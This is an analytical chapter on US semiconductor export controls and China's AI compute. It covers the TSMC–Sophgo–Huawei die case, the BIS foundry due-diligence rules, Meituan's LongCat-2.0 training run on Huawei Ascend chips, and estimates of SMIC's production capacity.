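Huawei, unlike Google, has a capable design but no legal access to TSMC's factories. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chips. In October 2024 it emerged that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, had found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2025). In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below.

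Two unnamed people quoted by Reuters said the die in the Huawei accelerator matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo (summarised in Cao, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, 2025). According to TechSpot, they said Huawei gave the design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC as its own. Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business with Huawei. The physical match is strong evidence of where the dies ended up, but the account of how the design reached TSMC depends on the unnamed sources.

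Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that government officials had put the number of dies at more than two million. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, told Reuters it was nearly three million. Huawei's later 910C accelerator combines two such dies, and Allen reported that about three-quarters of the chips survived packaging. On his figures, two million dies yield about 750,000 accelerators.

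Those accelerators can each perform about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so their combined peak speed would match that of about 590,000 H100s. That is enough for 180 yardstick clusters and equals nearly 4% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Huawei would still need HBM for all of them, and real performance depends on much besides peak speed. But even a fraction of that capacity is far more than anyone could plausibly assemble from the unusual processors that the rules overlook. The largest known gap in the chip controls therefore involved an ordinary AI chip made by the world's leading foundry.

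The file a foundry receives describes the shapes to print but doesn't identify the chip's original designer or final user. Even so, *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* (Tom's Hardware) argues that Sophgo's order should have made TSMC suspicious. The die had tens of billions of transistors and was expensive to develop, yet the order came from a little-known company with ties to a maker of bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC has since become more careful. In 2025 it ended its relationship with PowerAIR, a Singapore company, after an internal investigation.

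US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more. That would be far above the $300 million that the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for sales to Huawei. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for 56 shipments to the Chinese foundry SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) calls this the second-highest penalty in BIS's history. Since Seagate's penalty was higher, BIS cannot have fined TSMC $1 billion by then. It is unclear whether the investigation has since ended in a settlement.

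The United States acted faster against the buyer, Sophgo. In January 2025 BIS added it to the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive goods under US export law. Sophgo was one of 16 additions, 14 in China and two in Singapore.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

BIS also changed what foundries have to check. Since 2023 it had told them to treat an order as suspicious if the product contained more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. In the replacement rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained why this test had failed. Chips with fewer transistors could exceed the limits in 3A090, and a customer could order a die just under the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful. Foundries often couldn't check the customer's claims, because contracts might forbid them to analyse the design file and because performance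 is hard to work out from the file.

The new rule reverses the burden of proof. It applies to logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) that a foundry makes at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors. When the foundry or a packaging company wants to ship such a chip, it must presume that the chip is a data-centre processor under 3A090.a, whatever the customer has told it. It then needs the licence that such a processor would need, unless it can rebut the presumption in one of three ways. The corrected text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets them out:

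- A designer that BIS trusts states the chip's TPP and performance density, and both are outside 3A090.a. BIS keeps a list of approved designers. It also accepts "authorized" designers from Taiwan and certain allied countries that have no Chinese parent and agree to give the foundry information for BIS. Since April 2026 these companies have had to apply for approval, and their temporary status ends 180 days after they apply.
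- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and states that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company makes the same statement about the number of transistors.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028. The drafting is also loose in a later paragraph of the same note, which reads as if the presumption covered chips *below* the limits. BIS can't have meant that.

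The company may estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die area by the process's maximum transistor density. This usually overestimates the count, so a chip that passes is safely below the limit. In a close case, the company can use design software to count the transistors in the file.

The limit of 30 billion transistors allows less silicon at newer nodes. TSMC's 16-nanometre process fits about 29 million transistors in a square millimetre, so reaching the limit would take more than 1,000 square millimetres, larger than any single die that lithography machines can print. At 7 nanometres, with about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, it takes 330 square millimetres, and at 5 nanometres about 220. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres. The rule counts the transistors on all the dies in the final package, so a customer can't avoid the limit by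 splitting a large processor into smaller dies.

A chip's transistor count is easier to verify than its TPP, but it is only a proxy for it. A chip with 30 billion transistors and the same TPP per transistor as the H100 would have a TPP of about 5,900, well above the 4,800 limit. The foundry's statement only removes the presumption that a chip is controlled, so this chip would still legally be controlled, but everyone in the supply chain might miss that.

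The rule would almost certainly have stopped the Sophgo orders if TSMC had followed it. The dies were 7-nanometre logic with tens of billions of transistors, and Sophgo, as a Chinese company, could not have vouched for them itself. TSMC or an approved company would have had to package the chips and count their transistors before shipping them, so Sophgo could not have taken the bare dies away and assembled them somewhere else.

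### The change of November 2026

The 2025 rule still left Chinese designers two routes to advanced factories, since BIS had not restricted the transistor-count statements by nationality. They could have a phone chip with 15 billion transistors or a small AI chip made without a licence. Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) reports that several Chinese AI chip companies were still using Samsung's and TSMC's factories in November 2026. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a person with direct knowledge as saying that some of these companies had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process. Reuters could not verify the arrangements under which TSMC made those chips.

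The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, best known for its limits on renting chips abroad, closes both routes to these companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the aim in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as oversight of companies that seek advanced production in third countries. In the Korean trade press, 이 reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) that designers can no longer rely on a transistor count if they or their ultimate parent are in China, Russia or another country of concern. The same applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS fears that front companies could be set up with Chinese money. Designers in all these places now need BIS's approval or a licence for each chip. The change also affects the 24 approved packaging companies, six of them Korean, which had handled many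 orders from small designers.

TSMC and Samsung responded within days. Two people told Reuters that TSMC had told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customer had a US licence. TSMC will generally still make 28- and 40-nanometre chips for these customers if the chips use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Its staff must also check a customer's parent company, main shareholders, packaging suppliers and shipping routes, including when the order comes from a subsidiary in Europe or the United States. Caixin reports that Samsung told some Chinese customers it would pause deliveries of certain processors while it applied for licences. BIS's list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but no company from mainland China.

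The drawback of this approach is its breadth. The 16- and 14-nanometre nodes are a decade old, and as Morales points out in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (2026), the rule also threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars. Licences may protect some of that supply. If they come slowly, Chinese buyers of harmless chips will have a reason to move their orders to domestic factories, which would strengthen the supply chain that the controls are meant to hold back.

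Some gaps remain. The presumption does not cover planar chips at 28 nanometres, but these offer little benefit. The yardstick run would take about 29,000 full-size dies modelled on Google's first TPU, even if they were suited to training. The first TPU was not, since it had no HBM and worked on 8-bit integers. False ownership is a more serious problem, because the rule depends on where a designer and its ultimate parent are located, and a front company can hide both. TSMC's new checks make this harder, but the Sophgo case began when TSMC accepted a customer's account of itself. The rule also cannot recover dies that Huawei already has.

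### What a custom design costs

A company that wants its own chip has to design it, test the design in simulation, send it to the foundry and correct any faults in the samples. Reuters reported in February 2025, in an article on OpenAI's first chip, that sending one design to the foundry typically costs tens of millions of dollars and that the finished chip takes about six months to arrive. If the chip has a serious fault, the company has to repeat that step. Industry sources told Reuters that a single version of an ambitious AI chip could cost $500 million, and twice that with the software and surrounding hardware.

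Designing a chip for an older node costs much less. In 2018 the consultancy International Business Strategies estimated the cost of a complex design at $51 million for 28 nanometres, $298 million for 7 and $542 million for 5. These estimates include software and testing for large chips, so a simple accelerator that repeats one block many times could cost much less. Google designed, built and installed its first TPU in 15 months. That chip was small and did only inference, and Google had experienced engineers and its own software, so two years or more is a safer assumption for a newcomer.

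Design costs are fixed, so the design cost per chip falls as more chips are made. Spreading $500 million over the 7,000 TPU v5ps in the table would add more than $70,000 to the cost of each, while spreading it over a million chips would add $500. The high cost per chip at low volumes rules out small private groups and companies that need just one training cluster. Money isn't much of an obstacle for a state or a very large internet company, but finding a foundry that will accept the order is difficult.

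### Chinese AI companies as chip designers

China's large internet companies have designed AI chips for years and often had them made abroad. TSMC made Alibaba's 2019 inference chip, the Hanguang 800, at 12 nanometres, and Samsung made the first version of Baidu's Kunlun at 14 nanometres. Cao (2026), in *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip*, describes a debate in China over whether the next chips should be versatile GPUs or more specialised ASICs, with the technology giants moving towards ASICs.

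Companies whose main business is building AI models have also begun developing custom chips. Li (2026), in *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips*, attributes this to rising demand for inference, US controls that have made Nvidia's GPUs harder to get, and the limited supply and weak software of Huawei's alternatives. Custom chips are also easier to justify for inference, because a company that serves one family of models to millions of users knows in advance what arithmetic it will need and can spread the design cost over many chips.

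These projects reduce dependence on Nvidia, but each new designer also competes for the same scarce manufacturing capacity. Reuters reported in February 2026 that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was negotiating with Samsung to manufacture an inference chip for ByteDance, but ByteDance called the report inaccurate. Under the November rule, such an order would need a US licence if the chip used an advanced node. Caixin expects the rule to hurt Chinese model developers and benefit Chinese chip designers, foundries and equipment makers. The benefit depends on whether Chinese foundries can make the chips that TSMC and Samsung now decline to make, and whether developers can train large models on them.

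## LongCat-2.0: a large model trained on Chinese accelerators

On 30 June 2026 Meituan, a Beijing company best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0, a language model with 1.6 trillion weights. According to Reuters, Meituan said it had trained and run the model entirely on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, and was the first to do so with a model of more than a trillion weights. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) describes LongCat-2.0 as the largest model fully trained on Chinese chips.

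Until then, Chinese developers had used domestic chips mostly for inference. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, contrasts LongCat-2.0 with V4-Pro, a model of the same size that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April. DeepSeek ran V4-Pro on Chinese chips but did not use them for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

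### A training run of about 10^25 operations

LongCat-2.0 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights belong to groups called experts, and for each token a small network called a router picks a few experts to process it. According to Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, each token uses about 48 billion of the 1.6 trillion weights, or 3%. The number varies between 33 and 56 billion because some experts do no computation and the router can send easy tokens to them. Running the model therefore requires memory for all 1.6 trillion weights but computation on only about 48 billion per token.

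*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the usual way to estimate training compute. Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations per weight per token. The model card gives more than 35 trillion tokens for pre-training, so:

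6 × 48 × 10^9 × 35 × 10^12 ≈ 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate happens to be almost equal to the yardstick run, which is also the EU's threshold, so whether the model exceeds the threshold depends on details. 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, reports more than 30 trillion tokens of data, which would lower the estimate to 8.6 × 10^24. But the formula leaves out the attention mechanism, which compares tokens with one another, and the figure of 35 trillion tokens leaves out later training, so the full total is probably above 10^25.

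LongCat-2.0 took about three times as much compute as Meituan's previous large model. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes that model as having 27 billion active weights and 20 trillion tokens of training data, which works out to about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. LongCat-2.0 still took only about half as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in mid-2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times as much as LongCat-2.0. American developers rarely publish these figures now, so the gap with the best models of 2026 is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be smaller.

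### How good the model is

LongCat-2.0's scores are closer to those of American models than one would expect from its compute. It scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, against 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 54.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to 杨. It is weaker on tests of web research, science questions and following instructions, where it trails GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's technical account by the browser company Tabbit.

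Meituan ran these tests itself. About a week after the model's release, the major independent leaderboards had not yet listed it, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*. However, developers had used a preview version called Owl Alpha without knowing who made it, and by the end of June it was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That suggests the model is useful, though the preview was free.

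Meituan released a successor, LongCat-2.5, on 2 November. *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* (秦, 2026) reports that it has the same number of weights as LongCat-2.0, that Meituan again trained it wholly on Chinese chips, and that it scores between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on several standard tests. Caixin notes that Anthropic released those two models in May and July. By Meituan's own figures, its best model was therefore at least three months behind, and American laboratories had since released stronger models than Opus 5.

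Better training methods partly explain how a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could get this close. The same compute produces a far more capable model in 2026 than it did in 2022, so good scores do not show that Chinese chips can supply as much compute as American ones.

### Who made the chips

Meituan describes the hardware as Chinese "AI ASIC superpods" but has not named its supplier. The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* observes that Meituan's claim to have used no Nvidia chips rests on the company's own account of its data centres. Anyone can download the weights and test the model, but the weights do not show which chips it was trained on.

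The evidence for Huawei is nevertheless strong. Meituan said it had used the Huawei Collective Communication Library (HCCL), which moves data between Huawei's Ascend accelerators. 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026) states, citing its own unnamed sources, that the cluster had 50,000 Ascend cards and that Meituan is Ascend's largest customer among internet companies. Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX announced that their chips support the model. Those announcements concern running the finished model, so they are not evidence of which chips Meituan used to train it.

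Which Ascend chip it used is less certain. Most sources infer the 910C. xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, traces this inference to two technical details, 64 gigabytes of memory per die and network links of 200 gigabits a second. Another clue is that, according to Tabbit's summary, the chips were grouped into units of up to 48 machines. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, the large system built from 910Cs, has 48 servers with eight accelerators each. An analyst quoted by TechRadar took the machines to be Atlas 950 SuperPoDs, but Huawei had scheduled that system for the last quarter of 2026, after the training run.

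Meituan's figure of 50,000 chips may count individual dies, in which case it used 25,000 complete accelerators. Meituan said that memory was its main bottleneck because each accelerator had much less of it than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. A complete 910C has 128 gigabytes, but it consists of two 64-gigabyte dies, which Huawei's software presents as separate devices.

Chinese accelerators may also contain dies made outside China. Huawei obtained enough TSMC dies through the Sophgo orders to make about 750,000 910Cs, and Meituan's cluster would need only 3% to 7% of those dies. LongCat-2.0 is therefore evidence that Chinese companies can train models on Huawei-designed chips, but not that Chinese foundries can supply those chips.

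### The Ascend 910C against Nvidia's chips

The 910C's specifications are close to an H100's. The table compares the two with the GB200, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip sold in racks of 72. The power figures include each chip's share of the power used by its server or rack, and the last two columns are for the yardstick run.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | HBM (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Links (gigabytes a second) | Power (kilowatts) | Chips needed | Total power (megawatts) |
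|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 780 | 128 | 3.2 | 784 | 1.5 | 4,120 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 1.3 | 3,250 | 4.1 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,500 | 186 | 8 | 1,800 | 2.0 | 1,290 | 2.6 |

At equal utilisation, a buyer would need about 27% more 910Cs than H100s, and more than three times as many 910Cs as GB200s. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 cost about $8.2 million, or roughly $21,000 per accelerator including the network. At that price, the 4,120 accelerators in the table would cost about $88 million. Nvidia's 72-chip rack cost around $3 million at the time, so the same computing speed would cost about $54 million, but a company in China could not legally buy one without a US licence.

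The 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, well above the American limit of 4,800. In May 2025 BIS warned that anyone who uses Ascend 910-series chips without permission may be breaking US law, because the chips were probably designed or made in violation of it. The warning could discourage buyers in other countries, but the United States has few ways to enforce it inside China.

In September 2025, Huawei published plans for its next chips that emphasize memory and links between chips over arithmetic. The Ascend 950DT, due in late 2026, should perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as an H100. It has 144 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, and its links carry 2 terabytes a second, more than twice the H100's rate. Huawei plans to double the 950's arithmetic speed with the 960 in late 2027, and to double it again with the 970 in late 2028. Nvidia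 is improving faster on some of these measures. It specifies a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

### How a supernode makes up for weaker chips

Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them. A *supernode* is a group of accelerators with links so fast that programs can treat the group almost as one machine. An ordinary cluster has such links only among the eight chips in each server, while Huawei's CloudMatrix has them among 384 chips.

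This suits a mixture-of-experts model particularly well. The experts are spread over many chips, so at every layer each chip has to send its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts and collect the results. Over a slow network, the multipliers would be idle much of the time. The supernode's large memory also helps. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, for the weight itself, its latest correction and the running averages that smooth the corrections, or 26 terabytes for 1.6 trillion weights. An H100 server has 0.64 terabytes of HBM and Nvidia's 72-chip rack has about 13, while a CloudMatrix has 49, so a single supernode could hold all of it.

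According to Tabbit's summary, the supernodes raised Meituan's pre-training speed by about 30%. Meituan extended the idea in LongCat-2.5. 秦 reports that Meituan arranged the work so that most communication stayed inside a supernode, which, together with other changes, made one type of training on very long texts 86% faster per chip than a standard method.

The drawback of the CloudMatrix is that it uses more electricity. Copper cables can carry signals at these speeds for only a couple of metres, which is enough for Nvidia's single rack. The CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, so Huawei links them with thousands of optical transceivers, which also use power. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated in 2025 that the whole system draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's rack. The CloudMatrix is about 1.7 times as fast, so it uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation.

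This is a fairly minor disadvantage in China. The yardstick run would use about 13 gigawatt-hours on 910Cs, which would cost around $1 million at eight US cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $88 million for the hardware. Power would be a more serious constraint on a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, though building generators and grid connections quickly enough would be harder than paying for the electricity.

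### What Meituan got out of its chips

Meituan said it had improved utilisation by a factor of 1.5, but published neither the starting point nor the resulting figure. xyzlabs reports that Meituan achieved more than 30%, but that figure comes from a different project. 赵 (2026), in *三年蛰伏、匿名冲榜杀进全球前三，美团龙猫2.0能否改写“万亿级”参数模型国产算力新叙事？*, attributes the 30% figure to a group in Shenzhen that used 910Cs to further train DeepSeek's V4-Pro after its release.

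Meituan reported a steady pace of more than a trillion tokens a day. At that pace, 35 trillion tokens would take about 35 days, which fits its statement that pre-training lasted a little over a month.

1. A trillion tokens at 6 × 48 billion operations each is 2.9 × 10^23 operations a day, or 3.3 × 10^18 a second.
2. Divided among 50,000 chips, this is about 67 trillion operations a second for each.
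3. If each "chip" is a complete 910C, it was working at 8.5% of its peak speed. If it is a single die, the figure is 17%.

The true numbers could be somewhat higher, since Meituan gave its daily pace as a minimum and the formula leaves out attention, but they are still low. DeepSeek's published figures for V3, an earlier mixture-of-experts model, imply about 35% of 16-bit peak speed on Nvidia's H800, although DeepSeek did much of that work in faster 8-bit arithmetic.

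About 8,400 H100s running at 40% utilisation could have matched the throughput of Meituan's 50,000 chips. They would have drawn around 11 megawatts, compared with 36 if Meituan's chips amounted to 25,000 complete 910Cs, or 73 if they amounted to 50,000. Based on the specifications, four H100s should do the work of five 910Cs, but in this run one H100 would have replaced three to six 910Cs.

Meituan, a food-delivery company, used more than 10^25 FLOP to train LongCat-2.0 in about five weeks, so a policy that aims to keep China from training any model above that threshold has failed. A policy that aims to preserve a lead over China fares better, because at the throughput per chip that Meituan achieved, a run as large as Grok 4's would take about 970,000 of the same chips for 90 days. Higher utilisation would reduce that number proportionally.

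### Failures and silent errors

Large clusters break down often, whoever makes their chips. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A damaged circuit may also return a wrong number without stopping the work, and the error then spreads through the model unnoticed. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of these silent errors, reports that Meta blamed them for six of the interruptions, and that Google estimated one occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

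Meituan said it never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model, and that it cut its average daily failure rate by more than 70%. Much of the work went into making calculations repeatable. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Meituan kept the order constant, so a healthy chip always gives the same answer and engineers can treat any difference as a sign of a fault. Its software could also identify broken hardware, route around it and continue with fewer chips.

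These are substantial achievements if the account is accurate. But Meituan has not published the number of failures, so the cluster could still be less reliable than one built from H100s, even after a 70% fall in the failure rate.

### Other training runs on Chinese chips

Meituan's account is easier to believe because it is not the only one. China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, trained Xing 4.1, a model with 285 billion weights, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. Together, these chips have the peak speed of about 6,500 H100s. The cluster could therefore perform 10^25 FLOP in 45 days at 40% utilisation, or in about 105 days at the higher of the two utilisation estimates for Meituan.

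数智前线 lists several more:

- The speech-technology company iFlytek has trained its Spark models on Ascend chips since 2023 and is now building a cluster of about 30,000.
- Baidu trained Ernie 5.1, among other versions of its main model, on Kunlun chips of its own design.
- Moore Threads, which makes GPUs, worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to train RoboBrain 2.5 on about a thousand of its chips. That model controls robots and has only 8 billion weights.

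ByteDance's Seed-OSS is weaker evidence because its model card doesn't identify the chips ByteDance used to train it. The company released the open model, which has 36 billion parameters, in 2025 and said it was trained on 12 trillion tokens.

Other companies have not followed. DeepSeek reportedly still trained V4 on Nvidia chips, and 数智前线 suggests this was because DeepSeek put speed and model quality first. A large internet company that buys chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, told the outlet that it used them only for inference. Developers who can still get Nvidia chips seem to prefer them for training.

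### The software barrier

Software accounts for much of that preference. Developers usually write a model in PyTorch, a free framework for describing the calculation in general terms. PyTorch calls *operators*, small programs that each perform one step, such as a matrix multiplication, on a particular kind of chip. Operators for Nvidia's chips are built with CUDA, a programming platform the company has developed since 2006. Thousands of outside programmers have written and tested code for CUDA.

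Huawei has had to replace each layer of the AI software stack. CANN is its counterpart to CUDA, HCCL handles communication between chips, and MindSpore is its alternative to PyTorch. Few researchers outside Huawei and its partners adopted MindSpore, so Huawei also offers an adapter that lets PyTorch programs run on Ascend chips. A standard model may need only small changes, but a new design is harder to adapt because the operators it needs may not exist or may run slowly.

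Meituan ran into this problem repeatedly. Its team began working with about a thousand Chinese chips in 2023. For LongCat-2.0, it wrote its own operators for attention and the expert layers, and rewrote many basic ones to make them more precise. According to 数智前线, most of these would have been available ready-made for Nvidia's chips. iFlytek needed even more help, and Huawei assigned several hundred people to its project. At one point, more than a thousand engineers were working at iFlytek's headquarters.

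*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes a smaller team's more difficult experience running two large models on 16 Ascend 910 cards. Both eventually worked, but only after the team had patched the source code in twelve places, turned off several features that would have made the models faster, and built extra software to cope with recurring faults in the chips. The paper judges the hardware capable and the engineering effort the main burden. The work took place in mid-2026 and involved inference, which is easier than training.

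FlagOS, an open-source project led by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, tries to reduce the work of rewriting operators for each brand of chip. Its programmers write operators in Triton, a language not tied to one chipmaker, and a compiler translates them for each brand. The academy used a version of FlagOS to train RoboBrain 2.5. If it works well for larger models, an operator written once would run on chips from Huawei, Moore Threads and other makers. But general code tends to be slower than code tuned by hand for one chip, and Meituan still found it worthwhile to tune its own.

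When Meituan published LongCat-2.0's weights in July, it also released code for running the model on Chinese chips, as 凤凰网科技's *美团开源万亿参数大模型LongCat-2.0，同步开放国产卡推理代码* (2026) reports. This helps companies that want to use LongCat-2.0 more than those that want to train a rival.

The software barrier has therefore become mainly a matter of money and time. A state or a large company can pay several hundred engineers for two or three years, and the four months between LongCat-2.0 and LongCat-2.5 suggest that the second model takes less effort than the first. A small private group has neither the engineers nor Huawei's help, and it would get more training done on a few Nvidia chips than on a larger number of Ascends.

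## How many accelerators Chinese factories can make

Meituan's 50,000 chips were enough for a run of about 10^25 FLOP. Whether many other Chinese developers can match that or attempt much larger runs depends on how many accelerators China can make or import. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025. (One heading in the paper gives China 4.8 million, but the items under it add up to 4.6 million.) The projection used shipment data from SemiAnalysis and excluded smuggled chips.

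A chip count gives Nvidia's H20 the same weight as its B200, which is 15 times as fast. About 1.9 million of China's 4.6 million chips were H20s or similar, and together they were only as fast as about 285,000 H100s. China is therefore further behind when computing power is measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 11 million.

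ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two independent estimates of China's computing power, one based on chip supply and one on demand. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The demand-side figure depends heavily on one assumption, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk starts from a minimum of 558,000 and reaches 2.8 million by assuming that companies use only 20% of their total capacity. At 40%, the result would be 1.4 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It calls the middle figure roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about two million. On these figures, five American companies had four to six times as much computing power as all of China.

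### Printing 7-nanometre chips without EUV

Chinese foundries can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, because the Dutch government has not let the company sell them to China. SMIC, the country's largest foundry, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. In a single exposure, the best of these cannot print lines less than about 72 nanometres apart, measured from centre to centre.

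SMIC's newest process, N+3, needs lines 32.5 nanometres apart, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). The factory prints lines 130 nanometres apart, coats the sides of each line with another material and removes the original line, which leaves two thin lines in its place. Repeating these steps leaves four, at a quarter of the original spacing. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* notes that such methods make production more complex and expensive and put yields at risk.

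N+3 is SMIC's third generation of 7-nanometre technology. It matches the density of TSMC's N6 process. An analyst at TechInsights, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, found it well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20%, and thinks SMIC cannot get beyond the equivalent of 5 nanometres before 2030.

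The ban on EUV limits how good Chinese chips can be, but it has not stopped SMIC from making more of them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reported that one of ASML's DUV models could make 7-nanometre chips and was still legal to sell to China, even to some SMIC sites. Chinese companies had also stockpiled equipment in the months between new American controls and the matching Dutch and Japanese ones.

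A Chinese EUV machine would remove the main limit. CSIS reported that Huawei was testing a prototype and aimed to use it for volume production in 2027. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and SMIC's best process at the end of 2026 still uses DUV.

### Yield and the size of a die

Yield is the share of a wafer's dies that work. Tiny defects are scattered over each wafer, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. With D defects per square centimetre, the yield for dies of area A is roughly e^(−D × A), so it falls steeply as dies get larger.

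Epoch AI uses Huawei's Kirin phone processor, which has an area of 137 square millimetres, to show that a smaller share of dies work as they get larger. If 70% of these processors work, the wafer has about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the same formula implies that 18% of such dies would work. The newer Ascend 950 uses two 400-square-millimetre dies, of which 35% would work. Huawei probably made the dies smaller for this reason. It got many of its 910C dies from TSMC, but SMIC has to make most of the new ones.

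Analysts disagree about whether N+3 is good enough for such chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that yields will be too low for it to be viable, but Epoch AI believes that Huawei uses N+3 for the 950. A later TechInsights analysis, *The $100 Billion Question*, suggests how both could be partly right, since smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could bring reasonable yields and large volumes. The 950 has that kind of design. SMIC does not publish its yields, so the 70% in Epoch AI's example is an assumption.

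### From wafers to accelerators

Estimates of SMIC's capacity also differ widely. Patel and colleagues expected it to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026. *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, relays a Nikkei report that all of China made fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably per month, and wanted to reach 100,000 within one or two years.

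Suppose Huawei gets 10,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 950, half of the lower figure.

1. A wafer 300 millimetres across has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 177 dies of 400 square millimetres. Because the wafer is round, some of these would be cut off at the edge, which leaves about 143 whole dies.
2. At a yield of 35%, about 50 of them work.
3. In a year, 120,000 wafers give about six million working dies, or three million pairs.
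4. If 80% of the pairs survive packaging, which is Epoch AI's assumption for the 910C, Huawei gets 2.4 million accelerators. Their combined peak speed would equal that of 1.2 million H100s.

But according to Epoch AI, Chinese factories can supply enough HBM in 2026 for only about 240,000 Ascend 950s, a tenth of that number. Even if the yield were 10%, the wafers would be enough for about 690,000 accelerators, still almost three times as many as domestic HBM could equip.

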